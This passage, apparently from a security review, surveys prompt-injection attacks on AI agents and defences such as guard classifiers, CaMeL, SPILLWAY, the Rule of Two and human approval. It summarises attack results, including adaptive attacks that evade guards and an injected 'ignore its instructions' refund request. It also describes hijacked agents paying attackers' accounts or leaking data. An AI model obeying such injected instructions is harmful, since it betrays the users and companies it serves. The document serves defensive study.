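They attacked DataSentinel with a different method, training a language model to write better attacks through trial and error. Like the tests by DataSentinel's developers, these used text tasks without tools. The target model was assigned to judge a text's sentiment, and the attacker tried to make it detect spam instead, or the reverse. The attacks got past the guard in every case, and the target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no guard. DataSentinel's developers had acknowledged that it was weak against attacks that keep the same task and change only the result.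 The new attacks changed the task, which DataSentinel is supposed to catch.

### What human attackers added

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% within 800 tries. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29, and the best of them needed as few as 50 tries.

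The comparison favours the humans because a scenario counted as beaten if any participant succeeded, while the program had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest therefore shows that a successful attack exists in each scenario and that a large group will find it, but not that a typical attacker would.

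Most individual submissions failed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. MELON looks effective by this measure, though participants still beat it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without Protect AI's classifier and 32.5% succeeded with it. A classifier is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted a text that worked.

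Some of these rates round to zero, including those for GPT-5 behind Protect AI's classifier, although the paper reports that participants defeated every challenge. This apparent contradiction may arise because a contest submission counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, whereas the comparison with the search program counted any attack that achieved the attacker's goal.

Nasr and colleagues still see a use for classifiers, which are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. This may help considerably at present, because most injections found on public web pages follow a few dozen templates. A classifier trained on these templates would stop many of those injections, but it gives little protection against a capable attacker who targets a specific company.

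### A weaker attacker and a filter with a perfect score

Ma and colleagues tested whether an attacker with far fewer resources could also defeat these guards. Their attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only how often each text succeeds. It must write one text that works for several users with different requests, because someone who posts a hotel review can't know who will ask an agent about the hotel. It starts from existing attacks, and a language model then writes six revisions, each based on the results so far.

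This defeated PIGuard in 28.0% of 389 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, while static attacks had succeeded in none. The attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI's classifier, and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a fine-tuned language model that reads the user's request and deletes injected instructions. Two of the researchers had helped develop PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

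Attackers gained little from revising an attack more than twice. Their success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two revisions and 30.8% after twelve, so a company can't rely on limiting an attacker to a few attempts.

PIGuard resisted the search by Nasr and colleagues better than Protect AI's classifier did, but it did worse than that classifier in AutoDojo. The two studies used different settings, agents and attackers. The guards also worked differently, because AutoDojo removed suspicious sentences one at a time and let the agent continue. A developer who relied on either test alone might choose the wrong guard for a different application.

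Results also depended on the agent's own model. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded in only 4.6% of cases when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% when it used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But PIGuard reduced the DeepSeek agent's utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, a large loss given that static attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent less than 10% of the time.

Attacks succeeded most often when the user let the content determine which action to take, as in a request to complete a to-do list. In these cases, 54.2% of adaptive attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the action and all its details. The first figure represents 13 successes in only 24 cases, which were based on four user tasks. The same pattern appeared in AgentDyn's coding and shopping settings but not in its third setting, everyday errands.

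One AutoDojo run closely resembles the invoice example. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker tried to redirect the payment to another account. PIGuard deleted nearly all of the static injection, which was an open instruction to the agent. The revised injection contained the attacker's account number but no sentence that looked like an instruction, and PIGuard let it through unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill. The automated attacker had started with a case A attack and arrived at something very close to case B using only its success count.

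### How small chances add up

An attacker who can try repeatedly may do well even against a guard that stops nearly everything. If each try has a chance p of succeeding and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a p = 1% chance of success and the attacker makes n = 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th try. To keep it below 1% over 100 tries, the guard and the agent together would have to hold the success rate of each try to about 0.01%.

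An attacker can spread attempts across many targets. Someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of working, can expect about 100 successes. No single company would see anything unusual, so a limit on messages per sender wouldn't help.

Real tries are not independent. A classifier that blocks a text once will block it every time, so repeating it gains nothing. Some cases may also be impossible to attack, and then the success rate levels off. Nasr and colleagues saw this in their search, which usually made little progress after 100 to 200 tries. But when an attacker learns from failures, later tries are more likely to succeed than early ones.

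The results from Kurakin and colleagues show how these effects can balance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to 66% of the attacks within 150 tries. A constant chance of about 0.7% on every try would produce that figure and would give 90% at 320 tries, which matches the measured result. For Gemini 4 Argon, the same calculation starts from 13% at 150 tries and predicts 26% at 320, but the measured result was 34%. With 100 cases, chance could explain some of the difference, but a higher result than predicted is also what one would expect if the attacking agents were learning.

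Attackers can also use what they learn from one target against the next. In another test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues let the attacking agents add each success to a shared collection of strategies. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of cases that resisted 150 tries fell from 35% to 5%. The formula would greatly underestimate such an attacker if p came from tests in which the attacker starts from scratch each time.

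The built-in protections of three commercial models also failed against repeated attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model's context window. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually revealed them too.

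### Whether a second guard helps

A company might respond by installing two guards, so that an attack has to get past both. If each one misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, they miss 10% × 10%, or 1%, together. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. For two guards with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m),

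where r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent errors.

The correlation is probably high, because Protect AI's classifier, PIGuard and Prompt Guard all use versions of DeBERTa, and developers of such classifiers draw on many of the same public attacks. Adding a second guard also increases false alarms. If each guard independently flags 1% of harmless items, the pair flags almost 2%.

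Repeated tries weaken even the best case. At a combined miss rate of 1%, an attacker whose texts always work once they reach the agent has a 63% chance of success within 100 independent tries. At 5.5%, the chance is over 99%. An adaptive attacker also keeps the texts that get past both guards, which directs the search toward cases where both guards fail. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guards combined, but they give no success rate for the combinations.

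Their results do allow a test of another kind of layering. Replacing the ordinary model with Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, adds a second layer behind each guard. The next table gives the adaptive attack success rate, followed by the median number of tries in successful cases.

| Guard | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 14 tries | 96%, 37 tries |
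| Protect AI | 94%, 22 tries | 94%, 61 tries |
| PIGuard | 61%, 45 tries | 64%, 93 tries |
| Prompt Guard | 99%, 22 tries | 95%, 53.5 tries |
| Model Armor | 82%, 22 tries | 82%, 70 tries |
| MELON | 95%, 13 tries | 84%, 77 tries |

Without a guard, the special training reduced the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%. Against adaptive attacks, it usually made little difference to whether the attacker succeeded, but success took two to six times as many tries. By Anthropic's test for security controls, the second layer made the attack more tedious but not impossible.

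Forcing an attacker to make more attempts still helps the defender somewhat. A security team is more likely to notice an attacker who needs 77 e-mails instead of 13, if someone monitors the guard's alerts and connects messages from different addresses. This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise on a copy of the whole system.

### Results from newer defences

Developers of several guards have tested them against adaptive attacks, usually with encouraging results. Nasr and colleagues recommend this practice because developers are well placed to find weaknesses in their own designs. But a failed attack shows only that a particular attacker with a particular budget did not succeed, and some of these tests, including PromptArmor's, used weak attackers.

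AttriGuard's decision depends on whether the agent still proposes the same call in the rerun, so an attack can't succeed merely because its text looks harmless. In He and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on it, the few that succeeded all made the agent visit the attacker's website. Nobody outside the team seems to have published an adaptive test of it.

He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) propose a different response in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They argue that most defences fail because they examine text that the attacker controls and can always reword. The user's request is the only part of the exchange that the attacker can't control. Their method, RETA, therefore trains the agent to explain, before each tool call, how the call follows from that request. RETA resembles an alignment check that the agent performs on itself,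 without a separate model.

In the first stage of training, an attacking model generates injections against an unprotected agent and earns rewards for succeeding and for using strategies that earlier attacks don't cover. In the second stage, the agent trains on the successful injections and earns rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning about the request.

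The reward for variety addresses a problem the researchers found in a pilot experiment. They trained an agent on attacks from a model rewarded only for success, and these attacks followed two templates. The trained agent did better against similar attacks, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search then succeeded in 40.0% of cases.

The RETA evaluation used six kinds of adaptive attack with black-box access. Each succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% for the two models tested. These results are promising, but they come from 40 AgentDojo cases per model. The 2.92% average corresponds to seven successes out of 240 (six attacks on 40 cases each). An attack that succeeded in three of 40 cases would score 7.5%, but its true success rate could be as high as about 20%.

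He, Wang and colleagues also retested several older defences. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked strong against static attacks, which included PIGuard and MELON. These results support the earlier findings, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The static figures come from 420 cases, while the adaptive ones come from 40 that the researchers selected because the model was vulnerable in them.

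RETA's central rule may cause trouble when a user asks the agent to follow instructions in content it reads. The training rewards tool calls that follow from the user's request alone. A request to do what the supplier's e-mail says implies no particular call, so the agent must either refuse legitimate work or interpret the rule loosely. AutoDojo found filters weakest on requests of this kind, so they are the obvious place for an independent test of RETA, but no such test seems to have appeared yet.

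The defences that held up best in AutoDojo restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request in the AgentDojo tests, including open ones. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so outside confirmation of its result would be useful.

Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, is one of the few defenses that both its developers and another team have tested against adaptive attacks. Its developers reported that attacks on the model that updates the policy succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (LaunchSafe Research, 2026). Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison,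 but the other team's success rate is somewhat higher and still far below the rates against the classifiers.

Ordinary code also did best in the study that extracted secrets from commercial models. The study tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when a filter in the application's code checked each answer before the user saw it. This filtering was fairly easy because a developer can know in advance which secrets must not appear.

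## Limiting what the agent can do when screening fails

If a persistent attacker can eventually get text past the guards, a developer can still limit what that text can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so their designs give up some tasks in return for a guarantee about the rest.

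### Policy checks and the $10,000 refund

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) demonstrates a customer-support agent that handles returns. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short script to calculate any deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a confirmation. In the attack, a customer whose order cost $149 tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that prints the server's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys. This is a direct injection because the customer types it, but the same controls would apply if the text arrived in an e-mail.

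Saboo and Dong regard a standing instruction such as "Never refund more than the order total" as only a soft constraint, so they place three controls outside the model:

- A gateway applies fixed rules to each database command and blocks a refund above the order's value. This is a policy check.
- A sandbox runs any code the agent writes, with no network connection, little memory and a five-second time limit.
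- Each agent signs its database entries with its own key, and the database rejects entries without a valid signature.

The gateway stops the overpayment. A hijacked agent could still correctly sign a $10,000 refund because it has permission to sign refunds. The signature helps when someone instead bypasses the agent and changes $149 to $10,000 directly in the database.

Google's sample gateway is too crude to deploy. It blocks any order update whose text doesn't include "149.00", so it would reject correct refunds on other orders. It would even reject a refund on this order after a deduction, although the agent routinely handles such refunds. A usable policy check would look up the price in the company's records, subtract earlier refunds and compare the result with the proposed amount. Saboo and Dong include four automated tests of the rules but report no attack success rate or utility.

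A policy check guarantees only what its rule covers. The customer can't get $10,000, but might still persuade the agent to refund $149 for goods that arrived undamaged. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about Progent, whose guarantees depend on the policy written for it. The refund rule is easy to write because an order has a known price. A fixed rule for who may receive an e-mail is much harder to write, because the right answer often depends on what the user has just asked for.

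### Two models, only one of which reads the e-mail

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the system works like this:

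1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the e-mail and call it VAR1.
2. The controller fetches and stores the e-mail. The privileged model sees only the name VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller inserts the text.

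An instruction hidden in the e-mail can take over the quarantined model and corrupt the summary, but it can't reach the privileged model, which has the tools. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only if that answer is a choice from a fixed set of categories and code has checked it. Jacob and colleagues' shopping and calendar agents apply the same idea to numbers and time slots.

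How much an attacker can still change depends on what the quarantined model returns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so an attacker who controls a file can only get that file included. An attacker can do more when the model returns free text. In another of their examples, the user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss, and an attacker who plants text in the calendar can rewrite the message but can't add a recipient.

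In case A, the order to forward the inbox reaches only the quarantined model, so the agent never forwards anything. The attack in case B still works, because the privileged model pays whatever account number the quarantined model extracts, without reading the e-mail itself. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out this gap with the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted this as a flaw in his pattern and welcomed the DeepMind team's remedy.

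### How CaMeL tracks where each value came from

CaMeL, the system the DeepMind team proposed, keeps the two models but has the privileged model write a complete program before any tool runs. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = search_mail(from="supplier", date="today")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
make_payment(amount=bill.amount, account=bill.account)
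```

The system then works in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It calls the quarantined model whenever the program has to extract something from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value that record its source and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the account number has the same source label as the e-mail.
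4. Before each tool call, a policy check examines the labels on the arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes verifying such programs before they run, explains that an injection in this design can only change the value of a variable, not send instructions back to the privileged model. The policy checks exist to control those values.

The attack in case A fails because the program contains no step that forwards mail. To stop case B, the company needs a policy that no account number from an e-mail may reach the payment tool without approval. The interpreter then holds the payment because the number is labeled as coming from an e-mail, even though it doesn't look suspicious. Rewording the e-mail doesn't help the attacker, because the label stays the same.

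A legitimate invoice has the same label, so it would also wait for approval. As with the invoice schema, the company can avoid most of these delays by having the program take the account number from the supplier record. The policy must then accept a supplier's name from an e-mail but reject an account number from the same e-mail.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it assumes

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which requires every run to follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, for any values the tools might return. Untrusted content can change those values and affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a branch. The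 second part is that the interpreter enforces the chosen security policy on every tool call.

The first part alone doesn't stop case B. If the company has written no policies, CaMeL follows the plan exactly and pays the false account.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that attackers can use phishing or chat messages to get hostile text into the request itself, where the privileged model will read it.
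- The tools are honest. Qu and colleagues note that CaMeL assumes each tool does what its interface promises. A poisoned tool description could also influence the plan, so the company still needs to vet and pin descriptions.
- The labels are accurate. If a tool returns a stranger's text as company data, a policy check will treat it that way.
- The policies are correct and up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain them, which Willison says makes him "deeply nervous".

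The guarantee does not cover some harms, even when these assumptions hold. Qu and colleagues describe a paper containing self-praise that leads a reviewing agent to give it a favourable verdict. The agent makes no improper tool call, so CaMeL has nothing to block. Tallam and Miller describe side channels, in which an observer learns a secret from how the program behaves. For example, if a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, an observer can learn the number by counting the visits in the website's log.

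Another gap is branch steering, where the attacker influences which planned branch the program takes. Suppose the invoice program pays overdue bills immediately and holds the others for review. A supplier can choose the branch by writing "overdue". The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see the screen and has to prepare for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that a fake button can trick such an agent into taking a dangerous branch of its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes restricting the requests that leave the computer. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free text, or values that never appear in such a request.

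### When CaMeL agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to systems with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running on GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL without policies. An orchestrator could ask one agent to search a database and another to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but a planted database record contained an instruction to send the data to an outside e-mail address.

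The first two agents followed their original programs. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the planted text as part of the request and added a step that e-mailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is an example of the trust inheritance Schwarz describes, and it occurs even though each agent upholds its own guarantee.

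Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner sees the names of the data values but not their contents. In 949 AgentDojo cases adapted for several agents, the attack success rate across five models averaged 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks were static. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the test can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds to that model.

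### The cost of planning without looking

CaMeL loses utility mainly because its privileged model, like PlanGuard's planner, has to plan without seeing what the tools return. It therefore has the same trouble when information is in an unexpected place or when a user asks it to follow the instructions in an e-mail. It can also have trouble with the format of a tool's output, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document for every tool, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result.

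Reports vary widely on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs tasks about as well as an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a much larger loss. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

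Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the best evidence for current models. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, and counted only the 112 tasks that an agent could complete. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate of those two by less than one further point. The reduction therefore seems to shrink as models get better at planning. But these agents ran without any policies, so the figures leave out tasks that a policy would block or delay. One of the researchers, Shumailov, also helped develop CaMeL.

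### Labels without a separate planner

Another approach lets the agent read tool results as it works, then restricts what it may do. According to *SPA* (2026), a design called FIDES keeps one label for everything the planning model has read. It checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments.

*APPA* (2026) gives a simple rule for combining labels. Let R be the set of people who may read a piece of data, and let t be its level of trust. When an agent reads two pieces of data, the combined label is

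(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Suppose Ann and Ben may read a trusted budget note (t = 1), while Ann and the supplier may read an untrusted e-mail (t = 0). After the agent reads both, its context has the label ({Ann}, 0). The agent may then send information from that context only to Ann, and it may not take any action that requires trusted input.

Labels can only become more restrictive under this rule. After reading a few more documents, the agent may be unable to write to anyone or do anything important. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every item ends up with every label and tracking becomes pointless. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that FIDES therefore also uses a quarantined model, which keeps untrusted text from affecting the planner's label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes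 that separation by letting the model that reads untrusted text call tools, but restricts the calls according to what the model has read.

### SPILLWAY: checking only where an action goes

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, try to recover more utility by protecting less. Their main check covers only the target of an action, such as a recipient or an account. They observe that tools usually return genuine targets in dedicated fields, like an e-mail's sender, while attackers mostly write in free text, like an e-mail's body. The agent can therefore plan as it normally would, and ordinary code does most of the checking:

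1. Before the agent reads a tool result, fixed rules remove passages that look like instructions and keep a record of them.
2. The program collects every address, account or other identity that a read-only tool returned in a dedicated field.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the program looks up its target. It allows targets that the user named. It also allows targets from the collection, unless they appear in free text as well.
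4. For other targets, fixed delegation rules cover some indirect requests, such as writing to a contact the user mentioned.
5. If the program still refuses the target, a language model may reconsider. It has to agree both that the request implies this target and that the user wanted this action. The program never asks it about a target from a removed passage.

If an attacker can write only in free text, the lookup is guaranteed to reject every target that the attacker supplies and the user didn't name, however the attacker words the text. The delegation rules or the model can still let such a target through. The guarantee also fails if the attacker controls a dedicated field, such as the sender address of an e-mail they send.

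Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo's four settings with three small models as agents, using one static attack. The table gives averages as percentages. The attack success rate counts actions that reached a target the user hadn't named.

| Defence | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 41.7 | 30.5 |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2 | 47.4 | 0.0 |
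| MELON | 52.6 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| Progent | 43.7 | 37.1 | 3.1 |
| DRIFT | 46.0 | 45.3 | 1.6 |
| ROPE | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 |

SPILLWAY lowered utility by less than two percentage points when there was no attack, and it added under half a second per task in timed runs. The comparison does not include CaMeL. ROPE uses a model to set the permitted sources for each request, and it was at a disadvantage because the small agents' own models did this. When Claude Opus 4.8, its developers' choice, set the sources and GPT-4o-mini was the agent, ROPE completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 61.2% for SPILLWAY.

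The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the rules in step 1 explicitly recognise the test's attack template. But in a run with one of the models, the lookup stopped every attack even without those rules. Lim and colleagues then replayed attacks that other teams had optimised against other systems. None of 389 attacks from AutoDojo succeeded, although Lim and colleagues had used four of them to develop their rules. On a fresh set of 144 banking cases, 1.4% succeeded. Nobody has yet reported an attack that adapts to SPILLWAY itself. Lim and colleagues name the delegation rules and the model's judgement as targets for such a test.

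In case A, the lookup rejects the outside address if it appears only in the e-mail's text. In case B, it rejects the false account number for the same reason, but the model may then reconsider. When Lim and colleagues ran the model without the rules in step 1, it approved a payment to an attacker's account because the user had asked to pay the bill. The full system removes both the new number and any claim that a supplier's account has changed. A false number without such a claim might stay in the text, and the payment would then depend on a model that doesn't have the right number. CaMeL with a strict policy is safer here, but it produces more requests for approval.

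### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that doesn't want to rely on labels or lookups can restrict the combination of powers an agent has. Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in 2025, partly inspired by Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

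- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

The invoice assistant has all three. To comply with the rule, it would have to give one up:

| Property given up | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Pay from the company's own purchase orders, without reading the supplier's e-mail |
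| Sensitive access | Answer general questions from suppliers, without access to private mail, records or the bank account |
| External action | Read the e-mail and the records, and prepare a payment for an employee to make |

The rule excludes much of what people want from an unsupervised agent. Such an agent may not look up a customer's account and reply to the customer's e-mail, research hotels on the open web and book one with a company card, or read a public bug report and change private code. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, restates the rule for companies and acknowledges the tension between following it and keeping agents useful. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision such as human approval, according to a summary republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

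Splitting a task into sessions doesn't necessarily help. If one session copies the account number from the e-mail into a file and another uses that file to make the payment, the second is still processing the attacker's input.

The rule is easy to apply because it ignores how an agent works internally, but this means it treats a CaMeL agent like any other, even though the model with the tools never reads untrusted text. It also ignores how much damage an agent with two of the properties can do. An agent that reads public comments and edits the company's website can publish something harmful without access to private data. Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks deterministically, but this is a claim about the design, not a measured attack success rate.

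### Human approval as the last check

Policy checks, CaMeL and the Rule of Two all send some decisions to a person. When Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, he expected this to fail because people use an assistant to avoid tedious work and would soon click "OK" on everything. CaMeL's developers also warn of user fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. None of them measured how often this happens with agents. Willison's best example is the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

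If an employee approves 40 payments a day and one in 10,000 has a false account number, the employee will see a false one about once in 250 working days. Attention may fade because checking all the other payments finds nothing wrong, so the employee comes to see it as unnecessary.

The user also has to approve an action before the agent takes it, because they may never learn of an attack afterwards. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Will the User Ever Know?* that a successful injection can leave no trace in the agent's final reply. For the same reason, the approval request shouldn't be the agent's own summary. Ordinary code can show the user the actual tool call and its arguments instead.

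Labels that show where data came from can make approval requests more useful. An employee who sees only "Approve payment of $4,000?" has little to check. A better request would add that the account number came from an e-mail and differs from the one in the supplier record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data this way could make human checks more efficient, though they haven't tested it.

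Asking the user for approval less often should also help. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk. The agent could read public or open internal data after a basic check of its source. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. E-mails, payments and other actions that are hard to undo would need approval from more than one factor, such as a password and a phone. This would spare the user many interruptions during research, but few during invoice work. An assistant that handles mail overnight could prepare payments, but they would wait until someone approved them in the morning.

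## What AI companies deploy and what they report

Companies that sell agents to the public combine most of the defences described so far. They train the agent's model to resist injections, put guard models around it and enforce some limits in ordinary code. The mix varies by product:

| Product | Trained into the model | Guard models | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Resistance to known attacks | A critic for proposed actions and a classifier for web pages | Confirmation on listed sites, limits on web addresses the model writes |
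| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI's browser) | Resistance to attacks from an automated attacker | Monitoring, which OpenAI doesn't describe in detail | Optional logged-out mode |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Resistance to attacks, respect for refusals | A reviewer for risky commands, monitoring of the agent's behaviour | A sandbox |
| Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Resistance to attacks | Probes for tool results and, in auto mode, a classifier for tool calls | None in Anthropic's account of its injection defences |

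Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Spotlighting are services for other companies' applications, so they don't show which checks run in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant.

### Gemini in Chrome

Google lets its Gemini model operate the Chrome browser for a user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design for Chrome's security team. The planner, the model that chooses actions, reads web pages, and Parker calls it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection for that reason. Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses spotlighting to make it favour the user's instructions. Several checks surround it:

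1. When the planner wants to open a site that isn't on the task's list, a separate model decides whether the site is relevant. This model doesn't read untrusted pages.
2. While the planner works on a page, a classifier examines the same page for injections. If it finds one, Chrome prevents actions based on that content.
3. When the planner proposes an action, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares it with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. After a rejection the planner tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
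4. Chrome asks the user to confirm some steps. Fixed rules require this for listed sites, such as banks, and before Chrome signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which depends on a model recognising the moment.

The critic sees only metadata about the proposed action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. However, the planner reads the page before composing the action, so some of an attacker's words could still reach the critic if the metadata includes text that the planner wrote. Parker names the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome lacks CaMeL's guarantee because its planner reads untrusted text and another model judges the result.

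Chrome also limits where a hijacked agent can go. The full design keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version tracked only the second list. The browser can enforce the lists in code, although a model decides what goes on them. A fixed rule requires any web address the model writes to be a known public one, because an agent could otherwise leak a secret by including it in an address.

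In case A, the critic should veto forwarding the inbox. In case B, the payment fits the request, and the critic can't see the e-mail or the company's supplier record. Chrome would ask for confirmation at the bank's website, and the user would have to notice the false number.

### OpenAI's browser and coding agents

OpenAI relies more on training. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that improves by trial and error. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent on it, and the attacker reads the agent's reasoning and actions before revising the injection. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. In one of them, an e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

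OpenAI's attacker can read the target's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before outsiders do. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, access to the target's reasoning helped the attackers, which supports this idea.

The Atlas agent also asks for confirmation before actions such as making purchases or sending e-mails. Users can keep it logged out of websites, which limits what a hijacked agent can reach. OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests, which guards handle worst. An example is telling the agent to review their e-mails and do whatever is needed.

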